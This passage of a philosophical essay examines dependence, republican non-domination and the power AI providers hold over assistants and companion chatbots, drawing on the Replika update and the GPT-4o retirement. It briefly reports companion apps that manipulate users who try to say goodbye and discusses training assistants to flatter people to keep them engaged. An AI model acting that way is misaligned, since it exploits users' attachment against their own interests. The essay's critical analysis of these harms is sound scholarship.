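In Florida, only 42% of elderly people offered the allowance received any of it in the first year, compared with 82% in Arkansas. Brown and colleagues mainly blame the counsellors. Because the programme emphasised control and empowerment, Florida's counsellors weren't sure how much they should help with the spending plan, which involved a lot of arithmetic and paperwork. They felt that anyone who needed a lot of help with the plan probably couldn't manage their own care, so they gave these people too little help. Arkansas told its counsellors to get a plan finished within 45 days. Florida's counsellors had adopted the movement's language and used it to leave out the people who most needed support.

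Governments can make a similar mistake on a larger scale. Rogers and colleagues discuss a 2011 Australian proposal for national disability insurance. They admired most of it because it gave disabled people more choice. But it recommended reducing each person's support by whatever her family could "reasonably and willingly" provide, and it called families "natural supports". If a woman's sister is expected to help her but doesn't, the woman gets neither that help nor the money to replace it. If the sister does help, she may have to give up her job. The state spends less, but the woman is no more independent, because she relies on her sister's goodwill for help she would otherwise have been entitled to.

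Saving money was also a motive at Berkeley. The Department of Rehabilitation supported the students because it expected graduates to earn enough to pay for their own attendants, and it cut off students who seemed unlikely to earn that much. An official who sees independence as a way to end support has a reason to favor people who will soon manage without it over someone like Sesha, who never will.

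A test for protection therefore has to detect both mistakes. The activists' complaint suggests asking whether the protection leaves the person at least as able to direct, change or refuse her help as she would otherwise be. If it doesn't, and the protector then treats her inability as the reason to continue, the protection is entrenching her dependence. The Florida case suggests also asking whether she still gets what she needs while she is learning, and even if she never learns. The nursing home fails on the first question and the Florida counsellors on the second. The Berkeley ward did well while the students hired their own attendants, and badly once the state made that help depend on their grades.

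It is hard to know what a person could still do if others had done less for them. A woman with dementia will depend on her son more each year however well he treats her, so her growing dependence doesn't show that he has done anything wrong. But he may be taking over faster than the disease requires, and neither of them can easily tell. He can test this by occasionally handing a decision back to her, with help, where a mistake won't do serious harm. If she can still choose her own groceries when he reads her the list, he took over the shopping too early.

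## The kindly master: the republican objection to benevolent protection

A protector can meet someone's needs, leave her as capable as he found her, and still have her entirely in his power. Republican philosophers object to that power even when its holder is kind. (Their name comes from the Roman republic and has nothing to do with the American party.)

Republicans' standard example is a slave with a well-meaning master. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the law lets the master whip his slaves for fun, but he mostly leaves them alone. McBride (2015), in *Freedom as non-domination*, describes a pampered slave in a Roman household who does as he pleases. If freedom means only that nobody interferes with you, as Isaiah Berlin thought, this slave has a good deal of it. Republicans think he isn't free, because he can do as he pleases only as long as his master lets him.

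Philip Pettit, who has done most to revive this view, often uses the example of Nora, the heroine of Ibsen's play *A Doll's House* (1879). Ethics Matters' *Enjoying freedom of will and freedom of status* explains that the law of the time let her husband, Torvald, decide whether she left the house. Prospect's review of Pettit's *Just Freedom* summarises his reading: Torvald denies Nora nothing, but she isn't free, because she lives under his control. Ibsen's Torvald is less indulgent than this. He forbids her macaroons, and when he discovers that she once forged a signature to borrow money for his convalescence, he tells her that she may no longer bring up their children. He forgives her a few minutes later, once the danger to his reputation has passed. For Pettit, she would have been unfree even if he had never lost his temper.

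### Why unused power counts

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) defines domination first in a single choice and then of a person. Suppose Nora can spend the afternoon at home, at a friend's house or at the theatre. Torvald interferes if he locks the door, penalizes her for going out, lies to her about what is on, or credibly threatens any of these. He dominates her in this choice if he has the power to interfere more or less at will, whether or not he uses it. He dominates her as a person if his power extends to her "basic liberties", the choices that matter most for living well in her society, such as how she manages her affairs and where she lives.

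Pettit holds that people need only enough protection against others to pass his "eyeball test", meaning they can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Nora could fail this test without knowing it. Someone who learns years later that another person had such power over her was unfree all along, provided that person knew he had it.

One reason to think that unused power makes people less free is that it affects their behaviour. O'Shea, in *Civic Republican Disability Justice*, points out that it makes sense to flatter someone who could hurt you. But a liberal can also explain this loss of freedom. Matthew Kramer, whose work O'Shea discusses, says that a person who must grovel to escape punishment has lost the option of speaking her mind unpunished. O'Shea replies that a lenient master doesn't punish plain speaking, so on Kramer's account the master's slave would have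 lost nothing, even though the master could withdraw his leniency tomorrow.

A liberal could then say that the slave's freedom depends on how likely this is. Pettit agrees that the likelihood matters, but he thinks the slave has a further complaint however small the risk. A slave who is certain that his master will never change would still have a reason to want papers that set him free. The master might die and leave him to a nephew. But even if the master were immortal, the papers would allow the slave to do by right what he now does by permission. This seems a real difference, though one might call it a difference in status rather than in freedom.

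Niko Kolodny takes roughly that view. He thinks the basic problem is subordination, or ranking below another person, and Pettit's 2026 paper compares the two ideas. As Pettit reads him, power subordinates someone only when it affects how people act or feel, which happens when the stronger party uses or welcomes it or the weaker party submits. Pettit infers that, on this view, a Torvald who was full of goodwill, and perhaps regretted his legal power, would have solved Nora's problem without any change in the law. That inference seems too quick, because by Pettit's own summary Kolodny counts gratitude for unused power as a form of submission, and Nora might well be grateful. Pettit's better objection is that, on Kolodny's account, Nora could be partly to blame for her own subordination if she failed to be defiant.

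### A duty leaves the protector in charge

The republican objection to protective duties is that a person with a duty to protect ought to use his power well, but still has the power. If only his own will ensures that he does his duty, the person he protects remains subject to that will, even if he never fails her. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) quotes Pettit's view that freedom requires independence from "the will of others, even the goodwill of others". A protector's sincere moral conviction does not secure this independence either, because he could change his mind or give in to temptation. Pettit therefore requires external checks that would stop the protector from interfering even if he wanted to.

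Goodin also wanted to give the widow a legal right to her rent, but his worry was exploitation. A republican would want the same reform even if her brother-in-law would never exploit her.

The republican objection differs from the usual complaint about paternalism, which is that someone overrides your wishes for your own good. A kindly master might say nothing while his slave gambles away his own savings. A critic of paternalism would not object to this, but the master still dominates the slave. Interference can also occur without domination. In Simpson's example, a man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and makes her promise to return it only after 24 hours' notice. When she refuses him a drink tonight, she restricts his choice, but she does so on his instructions. She would dominate him if she kept the key for reasons of her own, even kind ones.

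The two complaints also call for different remedies. A paternalist can correct his fault by interfering less, but to a republican this restraint is only one more favour. A protector may fulfil the duty to foster autonomy by teaching someone to run her own life, yet keep a veto over everything she does. Once she is free of the veto, she may still run her life badly. McBride quotes Pettit as saying that people can be undominated without having mastered themselves.

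### Children and others who can't control their carers

The kindly master is a persuasive example partly because the slave could obviously manage without him. A newborn can't manage without her parents or control them. Pettit's definition barely applies to her, since it concerns interference with choices and she makes hardly any. O'Shea prefers Frank Lovett's definition, under which people are dominated to the extent that they depend on a relationship in which someone else has arbitrary power over them. By that definition, babies and Kittay's daughter Sesha are among the most dominated people.

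Pettit largely avoids the problem by limiting his theory of justice to adult, "able-minded" citizens and saying that special issues arise for everyone else. Jørgensen (2018), in *Care and its constraints*, objects that this leaves out the parts of life when people need the most care. Everyone has been a child, and many people end their lives depending on others, so a theory designed for the years in between is a poor guide to how much care a state should provide.

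Jørgensen's main example is a lonely woman, afraid of dying, who rings the municipal care office and asks for someone to come and hold her hand. The office refuses because hand-holding isn't a registered service, and she dies that night. Pettit would say she may hope for this from friends but can't claim it from fellow citizens, who must be free to refuse. Jørgensen answers that the state could employ people who are willing to do it. This seems right, but the woman was apparently able-minded. Her case suggests that people need more from each other than freedom from domination, which is also O'Shea's view. He notes that if domination were the only injustice, a government could cut disabled people's services, causing them great hardship, without doing them an injustice, provided nobody gained power over them as a result.

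Jørgensen borrows a check on parents from the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that every child should have several independent carers. Compulsory, state-regulated childcare would end the parents' monopoly on care and give a child whose parents failed her another adult to turn to. O'Shea discusses a harder problem that Marilyn Friedman raised. Anyone who can help a woman up the stairs can also throw her down them, so we can't remove the dangerous power without removing the help. O'Shea replies that a reliable system of review and redress can still ensure that nobody abuses this power with impunity.

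But Sesha couldn't operate any of these checks herself. If a Roman magistrate had punished cruel masters, their slaves would have been safer but still enslaved. A supervised carer differs from a supervised master in more than kindness, because the slave could have run his own life if other people had let him, while nobody is keeping Sesha from running hers. A reasonable aim for her is that no single person should have the last word, which is less than republicans want for other adults but much better than relying on one carer's good character.

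O'Shea criticises Kittay for defining domination as the use of power against someone's best interests, which leaves out power that a carer has but doesn't use. The criticism is fair, but Kittay's reliance on affection looks more sensible when the person being cared for can't complain. Review and redress won't help Sesha unless somebody notices that she is unhappy, and the people most likely to notice are those who are fond of her. A republican should therefore want her to have more than one such person.

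O'Shea would replace Pettit's standard with equal citizenship, an idea he takes from Elizabeth Anderson. Under this standard, everyone should have what they need to live as a human being, contribute to the economy and take part in politics, and nobody should be under another's arbitrary power. The standard is the same for everyone, though O'Shea accepts that some people with the most severe cognitive disabilities may never fully reach it.

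O'Shea's practical proposals suit people who can act for themselves. Other republicans have proposed a right to challenge disability policy before bodies whose decisions are legally enforceable. He worries that this would make disabled people supplicants who lodge a complaint and then watch professionals deal with it. He would rather see them educate each other through media that they control, and receive an unconditional basic income so that they can afford to leave a domineering partner or relative. He also warns that checks can get in the way of support, because workers who have to report everything they do will have less time to help anyone.

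### Could everyone gang up on anyone?

Simpson argues that if unused power makes people unfree, then nobody can be free. In one example, a slave has three masters, any two of whom could overpower him together, though none could do it alone. If one master wants to attack and the other two refuse to help, the slave is clearly at the mercy of those two. If all three are benevolent, the slave is safer, but only because one more master has become kind, and Pettit has said that kindness can't make anyone free.

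Simpson thinks the same is true outside slavery. A Dalit, a member of the group at the bottom of India's caste system, draws water from a well that his neighbours would once have attacked him for using. They have sincerely given up caste, and he no longer thinks about the danger. But they could still attack him if enough of them changed their minds, and only their convictions prevent it. Everyone, including kings and generals, lives among people who could gang up on them.

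The state can protect the man at the well, but then he needs protection from the state. Pettit relies on the people to resist a government that abuses its power. Simpson replies that people who can band together against a government can also band together against one man, so either the state or the people will dominate everybody.

In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) reject this argument, and Pettit restates their case in 2026 against a similar charge from Kolodny. He distinguishes between having the power to interfere and possibly coming to have it. Torvald has that power now, but the villagers don't, because they haven't formed a group that could act and none of them has reason to think the others would join in. Pettit contrasts them with hostile racists in a café, who dominate a customer even before anyone speaks because each knows the rest would back him if he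 told the customer to get out.

He gives a similar answer about resisting the state. The people can act together only through existing arrangements, such as elections, protests and lawsuits, and none of these is a plan for persecuting one person. Similarly, drivers work together to avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but this doesn't enable them to attack cyclists together.

This is a good reply to the claim that everybody is dominated, but a weaker one to the case of the three kind masters, because it would be strange if a slave could become free by acquiring two more owners who hadn't discussed attacking him. Pettit could say that ownership gives the masters a ready way of acting together, which the villagers lack. But what keeps the villagers from organising an attack is largely their decency, so the man at the well still depends to some extent on other people's goodwill.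 Simpson concludes that freedom requires civic virtue. Pettit could accept part of this, since he allows that social norms and the fear of disgrace sometimes protect people where the law doesn't.

External checks also depend on goodwill, because judges and inspectors have to be willing to do their jobs. The difference between a slave and a citizen is therefore a large difference of degree. A change in one man's mood can ruin the slave, whereas a citizen in a decent state is in similar danger only if many people fail him at once.

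### AI systems and the companies behind them

Simpson's problem concerns groups that haven't formed yet, but a company already exists and can make and carry out plans. In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) argues that technology companies dominate people through the algorithms that select advertisements and social media posts. In one example, a man shopping for an engagement ring uses a private browsing window so that advertisements on his other devices won't spoil the surprise. Hamilton compares him to a slave who flatters his master. The comparison is strained, as Hamilton partly admits, because the stakes are low and the private window solves the problem.

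His examples from social media are stronger. Researchers working with Facebook changed the mix of cheerful and gloomy posts in people's feeds, and the users' own posts shifted in the same direction. Hamilton concedes that later research has dispelled some fears about the effects of such feeds, but he thinks the companies' power to influence people is objectionable even if they never use it. That objection applies only to companies that could change their users' beliefs, since a company that couldn't would be weak rather than kindly. But studies of feeds in normal use show little about what a company could do if it set out to persuade people.

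The argument is more convincing for a system that does more. Suppose an elderly man relies on an AI assistant to sort his post, pay his bills and remind him to take his pills, and it does this well. If its provider can have it hide a letter, misdescribe an offer or refuse a payment at will, and the man can't manage without it, he is in something like Nora's position. He is less dominated than she was because he has more legal protection, but good service alone doesn't make him free.

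It is less clear whether the assistant itself could dominate him. Hamilton reports that Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram think algorithms can't dominate anyone because they have no will. They think government by algorithm could even reduce domination by leaving less to the discretion of officials, whose judgment may be swayed by pride or hunger. But they add conditions. If a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan, for example, customers must be able to challenge the result, or the algorithm may simply carry out the will of the people who made it. Jørgensen warns that if domination is the main thing we fear from carers, we will prefer robots to people, and the woman who wanted someone to hold her hand may get a machine.

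The claim that algorithms have no will is easier to defend for loan-scoring formulas than for AI systems that plan and carry out long tasks. Pettit doesn't discuss AI in his 2026 paper, but he counts a system as an agent if it reliably pursues a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of them. These AI systems seem to fit that description. To dominate anyone, such a system would also have to be aware of its power to interfere, and whether representing that power would amount to awareness is debatable. On Kolodny's view, only natural persons can stand above others, so neither the assistant nor the company could subordinate the man, though the company's executives might.

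If a capable AI system can dominate people, training it to be kind wouldn't solve the problem, because the good master is already kind. Simpson notes that Pettit does accept an internal check if it makes the agent unable to act, as a phobia would. An assistant with access to a person's bank account has some power over their money even if it is disposed to respect their wishes, whereas an assistant without access has none. And even if the assistant could never overcome that disposition, the person would still depend on the provider if the provider could retrain it.

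### Ways of limiting the provider's power

One remedy is to make it easier to leave. O'Shea argues that a basic income would leave a wife less in her husband's power even if she stayed, because she could afford to go. Hamilton doubts that this works online, because people would almost have to give up the internet to avoid Google's data collection, and those who quit social media still have to live under politicians whom other users helped to elect. The man with the assistant has a simpler difficulty. The more it does for him, the harder it is to replace. A right to take his records to a competitor would help. But if every provider has the same powers, he is still not free, like a slave who may choose his master once a year. The choice is worth something, since the masters would have to compete for him.

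User control deals with the power more directly. Hamilton welcomes settings that let people reject a kind of content or stop an app from tracking them, and he wants companies to explain their recommendations and make them easier to override. The best form of user control resembles the key to the drinks cabinet. In *Civic Republican Medical Ethics* (2017), O'Shea recommends "crisis cards", which record an agreement between a psychiatric patient and his care team about when the team may interfere. The man could similarly decide in advance when the assistant may alert his daughter. However, if the provider can later remove the setting, his control still depends on the provider's goodwill.

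Binding rules can prevent that. O'Shea argues that clear and enforceable criteria for compulsory treatment would make doctors' power less arbitrary, even if they treated just as many people against their will, because patients would know where they stand and doctors couldn't change the rules to suit themselves. A company's own policy doesn't offer this protection. Hamilton mentions Victor Miller, who used ChatGPT to create a chatbot candidate for mayor in 2024, until OpenAI blocked his access. The decision may have been sensible, but a private company made it about a public election. Hamilton wants institutions above the nation state to regulate such companies, because the companies work across borders and move faster than legislatures. Those institutions would also hold power that republicans should worry about, so they would need checks of their own.

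People also need a way to contest decisions when a provider breaks the rules. Following Sparks and Jayaram, Hamilton suggests an appeal to a human or to another automated system. The second option isn't much of a check if the same company runs both systems. Complaints work only for mistakes people can see. If the assistant never shows the man a letter, he won't know there is anything to complain about. Someone independent of the provider therefore has to be able to inspect what it does. Someone with severe dementia needs this even more, much as a child needs an adult outside the family.

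Binding rules seem the most important of these remedies, because without them a provider can make leaving difficult, withdraw settings and ignore complaints. Torvald couldn't have changed the marriage law by himself, but a well-meaning company can bind itself without new legislation by putting its duties into contracts that users can enforce in court. It would also have to give up the usual clause that lets it change the terms whenever it likes.

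## Replika and GPT-4o: what a company owes when it changes a system people rely on

Luka, the company behind the companion app Replika, could change its users' chatbots at any time, and did so in February 2023. Each Replika has a name, a face and a personality that its user helps to choose. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that the app had about 2.5 million active users and that roughly half of its users were in romantic relationships with their chatbots. A subscription costing $19.99 a month let people make the chatbot their friend, partner, spouse, sibling or mentor, and engage in erotic roleplay with it.

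On 3 February, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content on the app. Replika's maker, Luka, had 20 days to meet the authority's requirements or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. It tightened its age checks and also removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere, without warning. Chatbots that used to flirt with their users now replied "let's change the subject". On Reddit, where many users gathered, moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, Luka let people who had joined before 1 February go back to their original Replikas.

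Unlike Replika, OpenAI's GPT-4o was a general-purpose assistant, the default model in ChatGPT, but some people treated it as a friend or partner. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and cut most users off from the old model. The journalist Mathew Ingram, in *People fall in love with all kinds of things including AI chatbots*, thought one of the main benefits of the change was sparing people a bewildering menu of models. But thousands of users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for people who paid. In January 2026 it announced that it would retire the model for good on 13 February, giving those users two weeks' notice.

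### How users reacted

De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023. Before the change, users wrote about 23 negative posts a day and about as many positive ones. Afterwards they wrote about 141 negative and 60 positive. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, and posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321. The researchers found no similar shift in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023.

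This is good evidence that the change upset people, but it doesn't show how many or how badly. Unhappy customers post more than contented ones, and the posts about mental health were still only 0.65% of the total. Software also did most of the sorting. When two of the researchers read 100 posts that it had classified as sad, they found that 65 explicitly expressed sadness and 40 connected it to the loss of the user's Replika.

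The same researchers asked 120 Replika users to imagine permanently losing various things and rate how much they would mourn each one. On a scale of 0 to 100, the ratings averaged 64 for their Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. Users expected to be about as disappointed by losing a favourite app as by losing their Replika, but to mourn the app less.

In an experiment, 320 users of companion apps imagined that an update had either left their companion unchanged or made it cold towards them. Those with a cold companion rated their mourning at 51 on average, or 39 if the company let them go back to the old version. Those with an unchanged companion rated it at 8, or 16 if they could go back, perhaps because the offer made them suspect that something had changed. An option to go back seems to ease the loss a good deal without undoing it, though the participants were only imagining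 the update.

Ru (2026), in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, describes a later version of the research, which covers 54,861 posts and seven surveys. It found that people also wrote more about loss, and about wanting the old model back, after the launch of GPT-5. In *Disrupted Companionship* (2026), Do, Yuan and colleagues compared 30 such events on various platforms. They found immediate increases in expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal feelings, and most of these increases were larger when the company had removed features that supported the relationship. Ru notes that researchers can't determine from an online community's language how many of its members are clinically ill.

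The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* describes a Syracuse University researcher's analysis of 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o protest over GPT-4o. She concluded that the protest was mainly about having to switch without being given a choice, and found emotional attachment in about 27% of the posts. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (Eom, Renner and Chinn, 2026) reports interviews with 20 long-term users of AI companions. One described a change of model as having a companion "ripped out of my arms". Users who were less attached to a platform said they might move to another one, especially if they could take their conversations with them.

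### Who controls the companion

The philosopher Benjamin Lange (2026) thinks that people who ask whether a chatbot can be a friend should first ask who controls it. They usually focus on what it lacks, such as feelings. His paper *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* sets out three conditions that a relationship between two parties must meet to support the usual expectations of commitment, trust and making up after a quarrel.

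Suppose Ruth and Sam are friends. Their friendship meets the condition of independence because what each brings to it is their own, not specified by an outsider. Ruth's upbringing shaped her sense of humour, but nobody else decides which jokes she makes. The friendship meets the condition of non-control because no outsider can decide at will how either friend treats the other. Sam's employer can make him work on Saturdays but can't make him cold to Ruth. It also meets the condition of non-substitutability because nobody can replace Sam with someone else while the friendship officially continues.

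Replika meets none of these conditions. Luka sets the chatbot's tone and limits, and the chatbot generates its replies within them. Luka can change these limits at any time, or replace the underlying model overnight while keeping the name, the face and the record of past conversations. Users can adjust some of this, but only within the range Luka allows.

Luka could change a companion's temperament and leave the user with what looked like the same companion. Parents who hire a nanny have less control. They can set her hours, tell her to be stricter about bedtime and dismiss her, but if they dislike her temperament, they have to find another nanny.

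Lange calls this "unilateral relationship revision power", meaning that the company can change how the companion treats the user while staying outside the relationship, where the user can't hold it to account. If Sam turns cold, Ruth can ask him why, but a Replika user can only ask a chatbot that didn't make the decision. Lange compares the user to Roxane in *Cyrano de Bergerac*, who falls in love with Christian because of words that Cyrano has fed him. It would be no use for her to complain to Christian about the words, because Cyrano chose them.

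She could take it to Cyrano, and a user can write to Luka. Lange would say that such a user is complaining as a customer, not as a friend. That's true, but good customer service is still worth having. Eom and colleagues' interviewees found little of it. One received a "wall of legalese" from a Replika moderator, and another said that OpenAI had ignored a formal complaint for over a month.

### Why it is wrong to invite the reliance

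Lange thinks it is wrong to combine Luka's power with a design that encourages people to expect what they would from a friend. By "wrong" he means that there is a weighty reason against it, though other considerations could outweigh that reason. A republican's objection is broader, since it would apply to Luka's power even if nobody were attached to a Replika.

His argument has two steps. The first concerns cultivated reliance, which is dependence that a product was designed to produce or that a person's actions would foreseeably produce. A financial adviser, for example, might spend months winning a client's trust, until she tells him about her fears and her family and relies on his support. He can't then drop her and say he never promised anything. If he was following his firm's manual on how to build intimacy with clients, the firm has obligations to her too, because it knew she would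 come to rely on him and profited when she did. Companion apps remember what people tell them, ask about it later and respond warmly, and companies choose these features knowing that people will come to rely on the apps.

This step seems right. Goodin can accept it because people depend on the company, and a voluntarist can accept it because the company chose to encourage that dependence.

In the second step, Lange argues that something is still wrong even if the firm pays its debts, gives notice of changes and keeps to its contracts. The firm has led people to expect personal loyalty, which its structure can't guarantee because it can reassign the adviser or rewrite the manual tomorrow. This step is less convincing than the first. A hospital hires warm nurses knowing that patients will become fond of them, and moves them to other wards when the rota requires it. Few people would say that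 this wrongs the patients, provided the hospital tells them and arranges a proper handover. Lange could reply that the hospital can't rewrite a nurse's personality, but the patient's expectation that the nurse will stay is just as insecure. Most of Lange's practical conclusions need only the first step.

He is more persuasive about what he calls displaced vulnerability. When Sam tells Ruth that he is depressed, she can see his distress, she has probably told him secrets of her own, and he can confront her if she gossips about it. These facts give her reasons to treat him well. Someone who confides in a Replika is vulnerable to Luka, which may have access to the conversation but isn't a party to it, has confided nothing in return, and won't have to face the user if it lets her down. When the chatbot expresses concern, no one in the conversation is bound by what it says or able to apologise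 if the user is let down.

The user also differs from a patient, who was ill before he met his doctor, because Luka created part of the user's vulnerability. Many Replika users were already lonely or going through a hard time when they downloaded the app, but Luka gave them something new to lose and kept the power to take it away. Lange counts this as pathogenic vulnerability and thinks it makes the company's obligations stronger than a doctor's.

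He proposes three principles for companies in this position:

- A company shouldn't let a chatbot express commitments that the company won't stand behind. If the chatbot says "I'll always be here for you", the company should be prepared to keep it running.
- It should separate decisions about the companion from its commercial interests. Lange suggests independent review of updates that affect established users, compulsory notice periods, and limits on making money from what people confide.
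- It should either provide the continuity that its product implies or stop implying it. If it has to make a change, it should give notice, let users opt out for a time, help them with the transition, and allow them to take their conversations elsewhere.

Replika's slogan described it as "always here to listen and talk", which is hard to reconcile with the first principle.

### Informed users, small print and novelists

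The obvious objection is that Replika users know they are talking to software. Lange answers that the design produces the expectations anyway, and is meant to stop this knowledge from governing how people behave. That may explain why a user feels betrayed, but it doesn't show that she was entitled to expect anything. If she believes that her Replika loves her, she may be mistaken, and knowing that it is software should have warned her. But if she expects only that it will be much the same next week, knowing that it is software gives her no reason to doubt this. Similarly, a tenant knows that her landlord owns the flat, but still expects him to give notice before he knocks down a wall.

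A company may reply that its terms of service reserve the right to change or withdraw the product. For Lange, the terms are an agreement between a seller and a customer, whereas the user's expectations arise in the conversations. An adviser who has spent months winning a client's confidence can't cancel his obligations with a contract clause saying he has none. This seems correct as far as it goes, but a simpler reply is that having the right to make a change doesn't justify making it badly. The terms might allow Luka to remove a feature, but they don't make it reasonable to do so overnight.

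Proper disclosure could still make a difference. Suppose a company had its companion chatbot tell a user every month, in plain words, that the company might change its personality and would give 90 days' notice. She could then decide how much to rely on it, and would have much less to complain about if the company kept its word. Companies may be reluctant to do this because it would spoil the chatbot's effect on users, but that suggests the effect depends partly on users not thinking about the company's power.

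Novelists also control characters whom people love. When Arthur Conan Doyle killed off Sherlock Holmes in 1893, many readers were upset, but he hadn't wronged them. Lange replies that a companion app invites people into a continuing exchange and encourages them to expect the treatment a friend would give them. Holmes didn't converse with his readers. Readers could also still reread the old stories, whereas a Replika user couldn't open the version she had known in January. Luka's decision to restore it put her in a position closer to theirs.

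OpenAI has a better defence, because it didn't sell GPT-4o as a companion. Lange accepts that his argument is weaker for general-purpose assistants, but he thinks a company takes on some responsibility if it can foresee that people will use its product as a companion and lets them carry on. He calls this "constructive cultivation". OpenAI did foresee it, since its head of model behaviour had noted that people were increasingly confiding in ChatGPT and expected the bonds to deepen. The company could have designed the assistant to discourage such use. Because it allowed it instead, OpenAI owed these users some consideration when it withdrew the model.

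Lange notes that his objection would not apply to a companion running on the user's own computer, under her control, because neither Luka nor any other outsider could revise it. But she could then rewrite its personality whenever it annoyed her, so it would be no more independent than before, and the relationship would hardly be the kind that his three conditions describe.

### The company as a fiduciary

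In law, a fiduciary is someone who has discretion over another person's important interests and must use it loyally for that person, such as a trustee who manages an orphan's inheritance or a lawyer who acts for a client. In 2016 the American legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed treating digital companies as "information fiduciaries" towards their users.

Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised the proposal in 2019. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, summarises the main objections as structural conflict, the difficulty of enforcing such duties at scale, and the risk that the label would displace stronger measures. Structural conflict is the most serious, because a company that earns more the longer people stay online can't easily be loyal to someone who would be better off logging off. Legislators who have declared such a company a fiduciary may also think they have solved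 the problem and lose interest in changing how it makes money.

Lange tries to avoid these objections by applying the idea only to AI assistants that people use over a long period. He points to three features of these relationships. The company has discretion over things that matter greatly to its users, such as their mental health, judgement and time. Users can't adequately protect themselves because they can't inspect how the company trains or monitors the assistant. They also come to rely on the assistant more as they tell it more about themselves.

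These features aren't enough to make the company a fiduciary, because an employer can have a lot of control over an employee's welfare without being one. The company must also have undertaken to act in the user's interest, and the user must reasonably rely on that undertaking. Lange argues that a company can make such an undertaking through the way it designs its product. If it builds an assistant that seems attentive and concerned for the user, it invites her to trust the company, whatever the contract says. He thinks a general-purpose assistant meets the test once someone has used it for months, set it up to suit her and entrusted it with a lot of personal information.

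Voluntarists can accept this theory more easily than Goodin's because it bases the duty on an undertaking, but only if they allow that a company can accept a duty it explicitly denies having. This idea resembles Millum's view that a man accepts the duties of a father by having sex, whatever he says about it. The company has less reason than the man to complain, though, because it benefits from the trust and could have designed the product differently.

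A harder case for Lange is someone whom the company never encouraged. A lonely man might talk every evening to a rail company's timetable chatbot, though the company has undertaken only to tell him when the trains leave. If its staff learn that he will be desperate when they switch the chatbot off, they should at least tell him where he can find help. Goodin can explain this by the man's dependence, and a voluntarist can call it a natural duty. Either way, the rail company owes him much less than Replika's maker owes its users.

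For companies that are fiduciaries, Lange derives four duties. The examples in the last column apply them to GPT-4o.

| Duty | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Using control over the system in users' interests, and not putting the company's own interests first | Not training the model to flatter people so that they stay longer |
| Care | Finding out about harms that users can't see for themselves, and acting on them | Looking for users whose delusions get worse over months of conversation |
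| Candour | Telling users what they need to know to protect their interests, including changes to the system | Announcing the model's withdrawal in advance, with reasons |
| Good faith | Changing the system only for purposes that fit the relationship users signed up for | Not replacing the model just to impose the company's idea of how people should use it |

A company can breach the duty of loyalty without hurting anyone. If a trustee invests an orphan's money in her own business, she does wrong even if the business thrives, because her own interest gave her a reason to decide badly for the orphan. A company that profits from keeping people engaged has the same kind of conflict of interest when it decides how its assistant should respond to them. Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025) describes a plain example of this in companion apps that manipulate users who try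 to say goodbye.

The rule for such conflicts is that a company must eliminate them if possible, neutralise any it can't eliminate so that they don't affect its judgement, and cease the activity if it can do neither. Subscriptions don't eliminate the conflict, because a company still wants people to renew. To neutralise it, Lange recommends separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who decide how the assistant behaves, recording the reasons for decisions, and letting outsiders review them. He admits that this may not be enough. A company that trains its assistant on measures of engagement has built the conflict into the assistant's advice, whereas a financial adviser can keep her commission apart from the advice she gives.

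So Lange hasn't really escaped Khan and Pozen's first objection. He accepts that commercial assistants have a structural conflict wherever measures of retention or revenue shape their training, and concludes that if nobody can neutralise it, those measures must no longer shape training. His position is consistent, but it demands a lot of companies, and it's hard to imagine them adopting it voluntarily. Outsiders would also need access to the training data, which companies guard closely.

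### Notice, transition and continuity

Both of Lange's accounts imply that, before withdrawing GPT-4o in August 2025, OpenAI should have given notice to everyone who relied on it, including people who used it only for work and had spent months learning how to get good results from it. Notice wouldn't have been hard to give. OpenAI brought the model back after the protests, so it could presumably have kept it available while people tried GPT-5.

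OpenAI also charged for access to the restored model. Charging isn't unfair in itself, since running an old model costs money, but these users were already attached to the model and couldn't get it elsewhere, which is close to the kind of dependence that Goodin thought exploitable. The reversal didn't limit the company's power either. Users had the model back because OpenAI had relented, and six months later the company took it away again.

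In 2026, GPT-4o users at least had two weeks to prepare. That seems short compared with the notice expected of therapists who end treatment, especially for people who had talked to GPT-4o every day for a year. No one seems to have tested how much notice works best. More time might help people try alternatives and say goodbye, or it might prolong their dread.

Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, found that no platform had deliberately designed how its companions should end. They think ending a companion is sometimes essential and don't consider it harmful in itself, but they object to doing it without helping the user through the transition. *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, which summarizes the paper on OpenAI's forum, explains that users' distress depends less on the technical change than on how they interpret it. For example, some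 users see their companion as separate from the company that hosts it, so they can believe it still exists after the company withdraws the model.

A company can't solve the problem just by letting people take their records to a competitor. Users of GPT-4o could recreate their companions' memories and quirks on other models, but some said that nothing compared with the original. This fits research cited by De Freitas and colleagues, which shows that when people judge whether someone is still the same person, they give more weight to moral character and personality than to memory. A file of old conversations preserves the memories but not the companion's manner, which depends on the model. The file is still worth having, and providing it costs the company little.

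Neither account requires OpenAI to run GPT-4o forever. Lange says explicitly that a firm that cultivates reliance needn't sustain the relationship indefinitely, and it would be strange if a company could never withdraw a product because people liked it. A company that wants to remain free to withdraw a product should avoid implying that it is permanent.

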